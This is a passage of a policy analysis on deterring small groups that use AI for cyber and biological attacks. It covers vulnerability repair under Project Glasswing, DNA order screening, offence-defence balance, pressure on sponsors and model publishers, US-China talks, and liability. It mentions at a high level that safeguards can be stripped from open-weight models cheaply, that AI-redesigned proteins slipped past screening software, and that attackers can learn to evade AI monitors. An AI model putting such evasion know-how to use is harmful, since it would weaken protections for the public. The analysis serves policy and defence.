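Displacement can leave the public worse off. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, note that the kidnappings that replaced hijackings in the 1970s caused more casualties. From 1978 to 1981, some hijackers also got around metal detectors by using plastic guns or bottles of liquid that they said was flammable. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler conclude that governments have to keep updating their defences.

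CrimeSolutions reports that, in the pooled results of five studies, tighter airport security was associated with about 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, with no significant change in the total. This is weaker evidence than five independent studies would provide, because four of the five used data from the same two decades. According to Public Safety Canada's summary, the review that pooled these studies found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism strategy.

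Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, found a more mixed pattern among terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed the detectors. Some kinds of attack increased, but others decreased even though the detectors could not have stopped them. The effect probably depends largely on whether another kind of attack would serve the same purpose. Kidnapping a diplomat can win publicity or the release of prisoners, as hijacking could, but it doesn't give someone who wants to reach Cuba a way to fly there.

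AI probably makes it easier for cybercriminals to switch targets. A gang has to learn about a new company's systems before attacking it, and AI agents can do much of that work. Suppose that the group deterred from attacking the hospital has a 25% chance of success against a nearby clinic, with the other numbers unchanged. Attacking the clinic is worth 25 − 2 − 20 = +3 before subtracting the cost of switching. If switching costs 5, the group doesn't attack. If AI reduces that cost to 1, the group attacks the clinic, and the hospital's defences have moved the harm there.

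AI should do less to make switching targets easier for physical attacks, which may require new site visits and different materials. Nobody appears to have measured displacement by groups that use AI. If switching is as easy as this example assumes, a government gains more by protecting the weakest attractive targets than by further strengthening the best defended.

### Repairing software first

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find software flaws before attackers had comparable models. IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026) reports that about 40 organizations were invited. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after one month, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It adds that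 progress was now limited by how fast people could check, report and repair the flaws.

Repairs have been slow in the cases that outsiders can count. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, or 6%, according to its public dashboard (quoted in Openwall, 2026). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number strange and criticized Anthropic for not releasing enough detail for others to check its claims.

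By November, the dashboard showed 37,966 findings, most of them still confidential. Anthropic had publicly listed 7,349, of which 5,276 remained after it removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the 5,276 had a recorded repair. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis of the public data by the security company VulnCheck, counts 217 repairs, only 15 of them since September.

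The dashboard omits many repairs by Anthropic's partners. Mozilla alone patched 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in one version of Firefox, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Mozilla pays engineers to do this, but volunteers maintain many open-source projects. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

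*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is more encouraging. It uses all publicly disclosed software flaws to compare large American technology firms that had early access to frontier AI with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and still repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of newly disclosed flaws that attackers used in the first month dropped to roughly a third of its earlier level. Most of the drop was in flaws that attackers were already using by the time the firms announced them.

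But the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm goes from disclosing 100 flaws to disclosing 250, and attackers exploit six in both cases, the exploited share falls from 6% to 2.4% without any reduction in attacks. Disclosure can help attackers, because a published fix shows them where to look in computers that have not been updated. Mosk's results suggest that the extra disclosures did not have this effect, but they do not show that anyone gave up an attack. The American firms may also have differed from the Chinese and Russian ones in ways other than access.

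Repairing many flaws may deter few attackers if some usable flaws remain. Suppose a company's systems have 20 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding and using each one, independently of the others. His chance of getting in is 88%. If the company repairs half of the flaws, his chance is still 65%. The company has to repair 18 flaws, which lowers his chance to 19%, to get below the 22% at which the group in the worked example gives up.

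The organizations most at risk are those that cannot install security patches quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls them "trailing-edge" organizations, in contrast to leading technology firms, which can be expected to invest in new defences. A small hospital, for example, may depend on old software and have no security staff. Early access for the company that wrote the software protects the hospital only if somebody there installs the patch in time. Anthropic reorganized its programmes into three tiers of access for defenders in October 2026, but Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still regard fixing vulnerabilities as the main bottleneck.

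### Screening orders for DNA

Many companies that sell custom-made DNA check who the customer is and compare each order with the genes of dangerous viruses and bacteria and the genes for toxins. When a company refuses an order, it withholds DNA that could be used in an attack. Screening also deters an attack if a group expects a refusal, or a report to the police, and abandons its plan.

Screening of gene synthesis orders is widespread but incomplete, and in most countries it is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to screen orders, and by a common estimate they have about 80% of the world's capacity. In 2024, the US government adopted rules that would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days.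 The original rules did not cover private buyers, who could still use suppliers that did not screen.

Screening also has to keep up with AI. In a test published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer. The screening programs missed many of the new versions. After developers updated the programs, the programs caught about 97% of the versions that the team judged most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the test does not show how many would have been harmful. The results suggest that developers can fix a weakness in screening software once they learn of it, but that some designs will still get through.

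A gap in DNA screening exposes more people than a gap in one hospital's computer security. If a single supplier sells to a group that others have turned away, the resulting disease could spread to countries where every supplier screens. Groups that switch from careful suppliers to careless ones could therefore undo much of the benefit of screening. A group that obtains the DNA still needs laboratory skills, which novices in the trial with mid-2025 models mostly lacked, with or without AI.

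### Recovering quickly

Fast recovery reduces what a successful attack is worth to the attacker. If a gang locks a company's files, the company will pay less if it can restore them itself. *State of Ransomware 2025*, a survey by the security company Sophos of 3,400 organizations hit by ransomware, found that 53% had fully recovered within a week, up from 35% in the previous year's survey. Yet about half of those whose data was encrypted paid a ransom, so many gangs still had good reason to expect money.

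Large companies can take much longer. After an attack in April 2025, the British retailer Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for about six weeks. Jaguar Land Rover halted car production for about five weeks after an attack at the end of August 2025, and many of its smaller suppliers lost income although nobody had attacked them. Neither case depended on frontier AI, and Sophos's survey covers ransomware in general, but they indicate how long organizations take to rebuild. AI may not shorten that time much if staff have to check and reconnect thousands of machines.

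How much the ability to recover deters attackers depends on what they want. Backups reduce the value of locking files, but they don't stop a gang from selling stolen medical records. A political group that hopes to paralyse a city gains less if the power is back within an hour. Recovery does less to deter a sect that wants to kill people, because it can't undo deaths, although good medical care can reduce their number.

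### Whether AI favours attack or defence

The success of denial depends partly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Scholars of international relations call this the offence-defence balance, but they define it differently. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings, including the relative cost of attack and defence, the difficulty of attacks and the damage they cause. It argues that a single verdict on who has the advantage is probably not very useful. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the overall balance as unclear. The narrower question for deterrence is whether a small group becomes more or less likely to succeed against a particular target when both sides have AI.

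Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that the side that benefits from extra investment can change as both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarizes their argument for cybersecurity, which is that extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot. Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds the same share of them, independently of the other. The attacker can use only the flaws he has found that the defender has not repaired.

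| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 70 |

When the defender repairs every flaw it finds, better tools at first help the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, because it has already repaired most of what the attacker finds. But if the defender repairs only a quarter of what it finds, better tools always help the attacker. In this example, better tools can eventually help the defender only if it repairs more than half of what it finds. The low repair rates on Anthropic's dashboard are therefore a more serious problem than they would be if better discovery alone were enough.

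*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model in which a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it by investing heavily in AI. The model compares how much the attacker and the defender each gain from one more unit of AI. Attackers can also use AI to undermine the defender's AI, and they gain more from doing so the more the defender relies on it. Both arguments may be right about different defences, because a repaired flaw stays repaired, while an attacker can learn to evade an AI system that monitors for suspicious behaviour.

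The evidence on cyberattacks so far suggests that prospects differ among defenders. Mosk found that firms with early access could find more flaws and keep up with repairs, which is consistent with Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. IT Brew reports that in April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, forecast that attackers would benefit disproportionately in the near term because organizations installed repairs too slowly. That forecast fits the experience of the open-source maintainers. A small group with AI may become less likely to succeed against a large technology firm but more likely to succeed against a town council.

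Defense looks harder in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that finds attackers have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI could increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) offers a reason: even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Defenders also can't distribute a vaccine like a software update, because however quickly AI designs it, it has to go through trials and production before people can receive it.

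This advantage applies to someone who already has a working biological weapon. Small groups find it hard to get one, so their overall chance of success may be low even if defenders would struggle to respond to a release. AI that made laboratory work easier would reduce that difficulty, and defenders could not quickly compensate with better medicines. Ventilation, air filters and stocks of good masks would help in the meantime, because they work against many airborne agents and people can install or store them before anyone knows which agent to expect.

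## Indirect deterrence through states, suppliers and supporters

Indirect deterrence means influencing a group through the states, suppliers or supporters it depends on. A dozen people in hiding may own little that a government can threaten, but somebody rents them a flat, lends them money or sells them computing time. Indirect deterrence can work when a government can find the supporter, the supporter has more to lose than the group, and the group would struggle to replace what the supporter provides.

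Supporters are often easier to deter because they gain less from an attack and may have more to lose. In the earlier example, the attack was worth 28 to the group with AI before accounting for punishment, and capture would subtract 40. A 10% chance of capture subtracts only 4, so the group attacks. Suppose a businessman would get satisfaction worth 5 from lending the group money, but would lose his company, reputation and freedom, together worth 200 to him, if he were caught. The same 10% chance subtracts 20, so he does not lend the money.

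A witness made a similar point about states in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca. The witness would have worried a little less if every dangerous group had strong state support, because other governments can deter the supporting state. Al-Qaeda was harder to deter because it had no "return address" that it badly wanted to defend.

### Whom a group depends on

The table lists six kinds of supporter. The last column concerns a small group with a capable model, and the answers are tendencies.

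| Supporter | What it supplies | What it fears | Does AI make the group need it less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, usually a state | Money, weapons, training | Retaliation, sanctions, exposure | Partly: less for training, little for weapons |
| Host government | A place to live and work without arrest | Invasion, sanctions, loss of aid | Slightly: a smaller group is easier to hide, but its members still live somewhere |
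| Financiers | Money and ways to move it | Prison, frozen accounts, disgrace | Yes, if wages were the main cost |
| Computing providers | Rented accelerators or a hosted model | Prosecution, sanctions, loss of honest customers | No: AI creates this dependence, which ends if the group buys its own hardware |
| Publishers of model weights | The model itself | Lawsuits, sanctions, lost business | No, but the group needs them only once |
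| Sympathetic communities | Recruits, shelter, silence, approval | Reprisals, shame, harm to their own people | Often, because the group needs fewer recruits |

Threats against host governments have sometimes worked quickly. Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdish armed movement PKK, was based in Damascus, where Turkey could not reach him. In October 1998, Turkey moved troops towards its border with Syria and threatened war unless Syria stopped sheltering him. Syria made him leave within weeks, and Turkish agents caught him in Kenya the following February.

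Pressure on a host can also send a group somewhere worse. Under pressure from the United States and other governments, Sudan made Osama bin Laden leave in 1996, and he moved to Afghanistan. The Taliban government refused to hand him over despite United Nations sanctions. It still refused after September 11, 2001, when an American attack was nearly certain, and it lost power within months. A host may value its guests, its honour or its own supporters more than outsiders expect.

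Some sponsors are armed groups that governments are already trying to destroy, so governments have little left to threaten them with. Islamic State, which trained Boko Haram's fighters to use AI, is one example. AI can also replace training more easily than any other kind of support, because fighters who know how to question a model can use it to learn new skills without their sponsor's help.

Computing providers range from large cloud companies to firms that cater to criminals. A large company wants to keep its honest customers and stay out of court, so a government can influence it with modest penalties. But the company can act only if it can tell which customers are dangerous, and a gang renting a few accelerators looks much like a start-up. Other providers knowingly serve criminals. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company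 that had rented servers to the ransomware gang LockBit. Sanctions cut such a firm off from Western banks and customers, though they may matter little to an owner who lives in Russia and never had many honest customers.

### Threatening a cause

*Deterring Terrorism* (2006), by the political scientists Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva, makes one of the best-known cases for deterring committed groups. Its main argument is that a state can threaten terrorists' political goals, which it offers in reply to the common claims that terrorists are irrational, hidden and indifferent to punishment. Someone willing to die for his people's independence may still avoid an act that would make independence less likely.

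A state can put a group's political aims at risk by helping its local enemy, ending talks with it or listing it as a terrorist organization. None of these steps requires knowing where the members are. Trager and Zagorcheva thought such threats offered the best chance of breaking up al-Qaeda's network, because it relied on local groups with local aims. Those groups had reason to stay out of a global war if joining it would jeopardize what they wanted at home.

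Their evidence came from the southern Philippines. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) had thousands of fighters and wanted self-rule for the region's Muslims. It had let members of Jemaah Islamiyah, a Southeast Asian group linked to al-Qaeda, train in its camps. After 2001, the United States sent troops to help the Philippine army against another group. It could also have listed the MILF as a terrorist organization, which would have endangered the MILF's talks with the Philippine government. The MILF's leaders publicly rejected terrorism and distanced themselves from foreign militants. Trager and Zagorcheva saw this as successful deterrence.

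The other group, Abu Sayyaf, was much smaller. After police killed its founder in 1998, it turned increasingly to kidnapping for ransom. Since it had less of a political programme, outsiders had less to threaten, and Trager and Zagorcheva saw more use for force against it. American-backed operations in 2002 weakened it on the island of Basilan, but in February 2004 the group bombed a ferry near Manila and killed 116 people.

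The MILF may have changed course for other reasons. The Philippine army had captured its main camp in 2000, so its leaders may have wanted peace regardless of US threats. Some of their members also did not abide by what they said. In January 2015, the Jemaah Islamiyah bomb-maker known as Marwan was killed in a raid by Philippine police in an area where the MILF and a breakaway faction both operated. Forty-four police officers died in the fighting that followed. A more general objection is that damage to the cause would not deter people who care more about their comrades, and Abrahms argues that many terrorists fight for friendship and belonging.

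Trager and Zagorcheva may have been right about the MILF, but it was a territorial insurgency with known leaders and a demand that a government could partly grant. Abu Sayyaf is more like a small criminal group, and their method had less to offer against it. A cell that acts for a larger movement falls in between. Members who care about the movement may hold back from an AI-assisted attack on a hospital if it would ruin the movement's chances, unless they belong to a splinter group that wants that outcome.

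### Withdrawing approval

Groups that kill for a religion or a people usually need, or at least want, somebody's permission. Wilner uses the term "deterrence by delegitimisation" for attempts to make an attack less attractive by challenging its justification. Clerics, former fighters and community leaders are best placed to do this, because members may believe them when they would ignore a government.

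Al-Qaeda's behaviour suggests that it cared about such approval. Sayyid Imam al-Sharif was a founder of the Egyptian group Islamic Jihad, and his writings had shaped al-Qaeda's thinking. In 2007, he published a book from an Egyptian prison condemning much of al-Qaeda's violence. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, mocked the idea that prisoners could freely send out their opinions, but then wrote a reply of about 200 pages, probably because the criticism worried him.

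In May 2003, the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd issued a ruling that permitted the use of weapons of mass destruction against the United States. The Saudi authorities arrested him that month, and in November he went on television and withdrew several of his rulings. A prisoner's retraction persuades few people who already doubt the government, so voluntary criticism is more useful.

Public disgust can also restrain a small group, at least for a time. In August 1998, the Real IRA, a splinter group opposed to the Northern Ireland peace agreement, killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh. Irish nationalists condemned the attack, and the group announced a ceasefire within about a month, although it was bombing again by 2000. In Pew Research Center surveys in Jordan, the share of people who said they had confidence in bin Laden fell from about 60% in 2005 to 24% in 2006. Between the surveys, al-Qaeda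 in Iraq bombed three hotels in Amman. The loss of sympathy made recruiting harder, but it came only after the attack.

AI weakens deterrence by delegitimisation when it does the work of recruits and helpers whom a group once needed approval to attract. Four people with a capable model need fewer volunteers, and a gang that only wants money does not depend on religious approval anyway. Aum Shinrikyo's members looked to their founder for permission, so condemnation by other Buddhists would hardly have mattered to them. Delegitimisation is more promising against a cell that hopes its attack will inspire a wider public, because even with AI writing its propaganda, the cell cannot make people approve of the attack.

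### The comparison with nuclear terrorism

American leaders justified invading Iraq in 2003 partly by the fear that a state would secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenged that fear in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013). A state might arm terrorists if it could destroy an enemy anonymously and so escape retaliation. Lieber and Press therefore examined in two steps how likely such a state was to stay anonymous.

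Lieber and Press examined records from a decade of attacks and found that investigators usually identified the terrorists when an attack killed many people. The rate was 97% for attacks on the United States or a major ally that killed at least ten people. Lieber and Press also thought that identifying the group would lead investigators to its sponsor, because few states sponsor terrorism, few groups have several sponsors, and only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A leader who understood this would be as afraid to give terrorists a bomb as to use it directly.

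The 97% figure comes mostly from bombings and shootings. These attacks leave bodies, vehicles and witnesses, and many groups claim responsibility for them. A group that wanted to hide its role might be identified less often. The argument also covers only deliberate transfers. A state cannot be deterred in the same way from losing a bomb to thieves, although the threat of blame may make it guard its weapons more carefully.

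For AI models, the second step is weaker. Suppose investigators identify a gang and prove that it used a particular open model. They have found the source, but the developer gave the same file to everyone, usually lawfully, and may never have heard of the gang. Retaliating against the developer's government would mean punishing it for the release of a model that thousands of hospitals, universities and companies also used. A state that wanted to arm the gang could avoid the risk of a secret transfer by encouraging a company to publish its model.

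Copying also makes a secret transfer harder to notice. If a state gives away a bomb, inspectors or spies may discover that it is missing, but a state that gives away model weights still has its own copy. If the weights later turn up with a gang, the state can claim that thieves took them, which would often be plausible.

Lieber and Press's reasoning fits fairly well if a gang is found with an unpublished model that only one or two governments could have built, because there would be as few suspects as for a nuclear bomb. A government that expected such a discovery would have reason not to share its best cyber models with criminals it sometimes works with. Deterrence would still depend on other governments finding the gang's copy and rejecting any claim that it was stolen.

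Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant in a dialogue between American and Chinese scholars, attributes the relative success of nuclear controls to tight control of materials, laws that make governments police their own companies and citizens, and agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Zheng doubts that the controls on materials would work for AI, because it is cheap, widely sold and useful for ordinary purposes. The laws and the agreement could be carried over, at least in part, because they depend on what governments are willing to do rather than on uranium being scarce.

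### What the law asks of states

International law already requires governments to act against some groups within their reach. The main obligations come from two decisions that the UN Security Council made under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Both decisions bind every member state.

Resolution 1373, adopted two weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, requires states to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. States must not give active or passive support to people involved in terrorist acts, and must work to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires states to prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to prohibit helping or financing such attempts. States must also control related materials, a term that includes technology on national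 control lists.

Under an older rule that applies outside terrorism, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts against other states' rights. The International Court of Justice stated this rule in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors in 1946. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but held it responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. Lawyers now argue over how far this duty extends to cyberattacks that pass through a country's servers.

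These rules already cover some uses of AI. A company that knowingly adapted a model to help a group make a biological weapon would be giving the kind of assistance that resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit. A government that knew a cell was attacking foreign hospitals from servers in its territory, and could stop it, would have trouble justifying inaction.

Publishing a general-purpose model is different, because the publisher usually has no particular group in mind and the government knows of no attack. Several things would have to change before the resolutions clearly covered it:

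- Governments would have to agree which models count, perhaps by testing whether they give substantial help with a biological weapon or can break into defended networks.
- They would have to put those models on their control lists and decide whether publication counts as a transfer. In January 2025, the United States added the weights of the most powerful closed models to its list but exempted published weights. It announced in May that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply.
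- The Security Council would have to extend resolution 1540 beyond nuclear, chemical and biological weapons if it wanted to cover cyberattacks. Resolution 1373 covers terrorism by any means but leaves out gangs that only want money.
- States would need a standard of reasonable care, such as testing a model before release and acting on warnings about named groups.

Controls would still have to apply before a model's weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of the weights once they are released. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, and their companies make most of the leading models, so neither the law nor its enforcement is likely to achieve much unless both countries agree.

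### Cooperation between the United States and China

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Four participants discussed small groups in a joint essay collection. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan makes three proposals for the US and Chinese governments.

The first is a common set of safeguards, including limits on model answers about cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Chan wants to stop groups from choosing whichever country's models are least restrictive. The concern is realistic, since former Boko Haram members described using American chatbots alongside Chinese ones. Common safeguards would help most with hosted models, because a group can remove the safeguards from a model if it has the weights.

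Chan also wants the governments to share information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their requests, patterns of behaviour and probable identities. Companies in one country could then watch for groups that a company in the other had banned. The governments would first have to agree on which groups to include. They have disagreed before. In 2020, the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorism lists, saying there was no credible evidence that it still existed, and China objected. They would probably disagree less about criminal gangs and apocalyptic sects.

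Chan's last proposal is a hotline between two countries, for use when a group attacks one and makes the attack appear to come from the other. The hotline would reduce the damage such a deception could do, and so give groups less reason to try it.

The other essays mostly support these ideas but doubt that they are enough. Qi Haotian is more optimistic than Michael O'Hanlon, provided that the two countries take on narrow problems, move in small steps and avoid restrictions that hold back poorer countries. O'Hanlon expects AI and biology to be harder to regulate than nuclear arms because computers and laboratories don't occupy large, distinctive sites. He thinks the measures will work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other, and he even calls for a settlement between China and Taiwan.

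Zheng objects that two states are not enough, because AI spreads quickly across borders and a group could work from whichever country has the weakest rules. Zheng wants the United States and China to agree to forbid a few uses of AI, then take those prohibitions to regional bodies and the United Nations. The objection is strongest for open models, which a group can run in any country that has the hardware. For the most capable hosted models, an agreement between the two governments would cover most of the market.

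Official talks have moved faster than the essays might suggest, though mainly in announcements. In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the technology "Super Intelligence". According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), an Arabic news report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks before the summit had covered cyberattacks by non-state actors.

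In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on when to pass on a warning. In the same article, Melanie Sisson of Brookings separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A group's attack would be deliberate, which raises a harder problem because a government may not want to reveal how it learned of a plot.

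Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still left out who would staff the incident channel and what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

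President Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. By Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. There is little public evidence that the channel has carried a warning or that the governments have exchanged information about any group.

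### The dispute over Chinese open models

While the two governments were preparing to talk, US officials were considering penalties for Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. The dispute grew after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the White House considered adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed foreign organizations without a licence. The administration also accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which the company denied.

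Much of the American technology industry opposed restrictions. Thorbecke's *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* describes a letter from 179 start-ups and founders against a ban, and another in defence of open models from companies that included Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic signed neither. Many of the signatories had a commercial interest, since open models increase demand for chips and rented computers. Anthropic had one too, because it sells access to closed models and would gain if cheap competitors disappeared.

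Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation. In November, officials were discussing a milder measure that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes it as a way to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing.

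On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a report on Chinese models. It cites an American developer's finding that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but a US government institute also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open model yet at cyberattacks. The committees add that anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

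The committees also point to South Korea, where intruders broke into several large banks within days in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Indirect deterrence would need to prevent attacks like this, although the committees do not establish that a small independent group was responsible.

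The lawmakers' recommendations would do little to stop small groups from using Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they include banning the models from federal systems and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These measures would keep American organizations from depending on the models, but a gang that wants to use one against a bank could still download it. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the lawmakers' report vague about the specific risks to firms and prefers its proposal to build American open models. That might reduce dependence on China, but it would also give small groups more good models to choose from.

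Zhipu's case suggests that the Entity List is a weak deterrent to publication, because the company was already on the list when it published its model. The case is limited evidence, since the US government had listed Zhipu for other reasons and never offered to remove it in return for restraint. But a company already on the list has less to lose by publishing again.

Pressure could also come from the Chinese government, which has its own reasons to worry about models that anyone can use for attacks. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's July speech called for openness but also for security and control, and thinks China has not yet decided how to balance them. A Chinese rule requiring tests before release would constrain Chinese publishers far more effectively than any American sanction.

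### Whether to make publishers liable

Another way to influence publishers is to make them pay for some of the harm that others do with their models. The prospect of liability could affect what a company releases next, though it would not recall a model already published. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft law that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The duty's effect on publishers would depend heavily on how it applied to open weights.

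The case for liability is that a publisher can test a model before release more cheaply than potential victims can protect themselves. The publisher gains customers and reputation from the release, while a hospital or bank bears the cost of an attack. If the publisher expected to pay for such damage, it would have a reason to test more carefully, remove dangerous knowledge before release, or give defenders the model first. Insurers might also require these steps.

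But liability can deter too much or too little. Suppose a release is worth $50 million to its publisher and $300 million to everyone else who uses the model. There is a 0.1% chance that it will enable an attack costing $100 billion, so the expected harm is $100 million. The total benefit of $350 million exceeds the expected harm, but a publisher that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $50 million and would not release the model.

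Now suppose that the chance of an attack is 0.5%. The expected harm is $500 million, which exceeds the total benefit of $350 million, so the company should not publish. But if the company has only $5 billion, it cannot pay more than that, and its expected payment is $25 million. This is half of what it gains from publishing, so it publishes. Liability therefore works badly for rare disasters whose damage exceeds the responsible company's assets.

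A victim would also find it hard to prove that the model made a difference, since the attackers might have used another one, and that the publisher should be liable for a crime it did not intend. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack in Istanbul merely by letting the group use their services. A publisher of weights is usually even further removed from the attacker, since it has no account to close. Congress could set a different rule for AI, but victims would still find it hard to collect damages from a company in China through American courts. If only American publishers faced liability, groups could use Chinese models instead, and American firms would have a reason to stop publishing weights.

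A narrower rule would make a publisher liable only if it skipped specified tests or ignored a serious result. This would avoid punishing careful companies for every crime committed with their models, and courts would not have to estimate the chance of a rare disaster. The rule would still depend on tests that measure uplift well. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a reward instead. American companies could cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they agreed to publish capable models on a schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. The checks might make each release safer, but the scheme is meant to increase the number of releases.

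### A declared policy

A threat can deter a sponsor or supplier only if they know about it in advance. For example, after the first North Korean nuclear test in October 2006, President George W. Bush said the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable for passing nuclear weapons or material to other states or non-state groups. In 2008, his administration extended the warning to anyone who helped terrorists obtain or use weapons of mass destruction.

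Several experts want a declared policy for AI, but mainly to deter states. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Respondents ranked a national deterrence strategy first in importance, but it was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities. The strategy would aim to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI systems. That would help indirectly with small groups, since they might later obtain model weights that a state had stolen.

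A policy aimed at suppliers would need to name acts that governments can recognize and suppliers can avoid. A government could warn another state against giving unpublished weights to an armed group, or against protecting a gang after receiving evidence of its attacks. Threatening retaliation for lawful publication would work poorly. American companies also publish weights, so a threat against any country whose open model was used in an attack would apply equally to the United States, and few governments would believe it.

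## Negotiating limits on a group's violence or an end to it

A government that cannot deter a group may still be able to reach an agreement with it. The agreement might end the group's violence or only limit it, for example by ruling out attacks on hospitals. Both sides have a reason to consider one, because settling would spare them the losses of further fighting.

### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put this reasoning in simple mathematical form. He wrote about states, but the arithmetic also applies to a government and a group that dispute something they could share, such as power over a region. Let the stake be worth 1. If they fight, the group wins all of it with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. The group loses g from the fighting itself and the government loses h, in the same units as the stake.

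- The group expects p − g from fighting, so it prefers any share larger than that.
- The state expects 1 − p − h, so it would rather give up any share smaller than p + h than fight.

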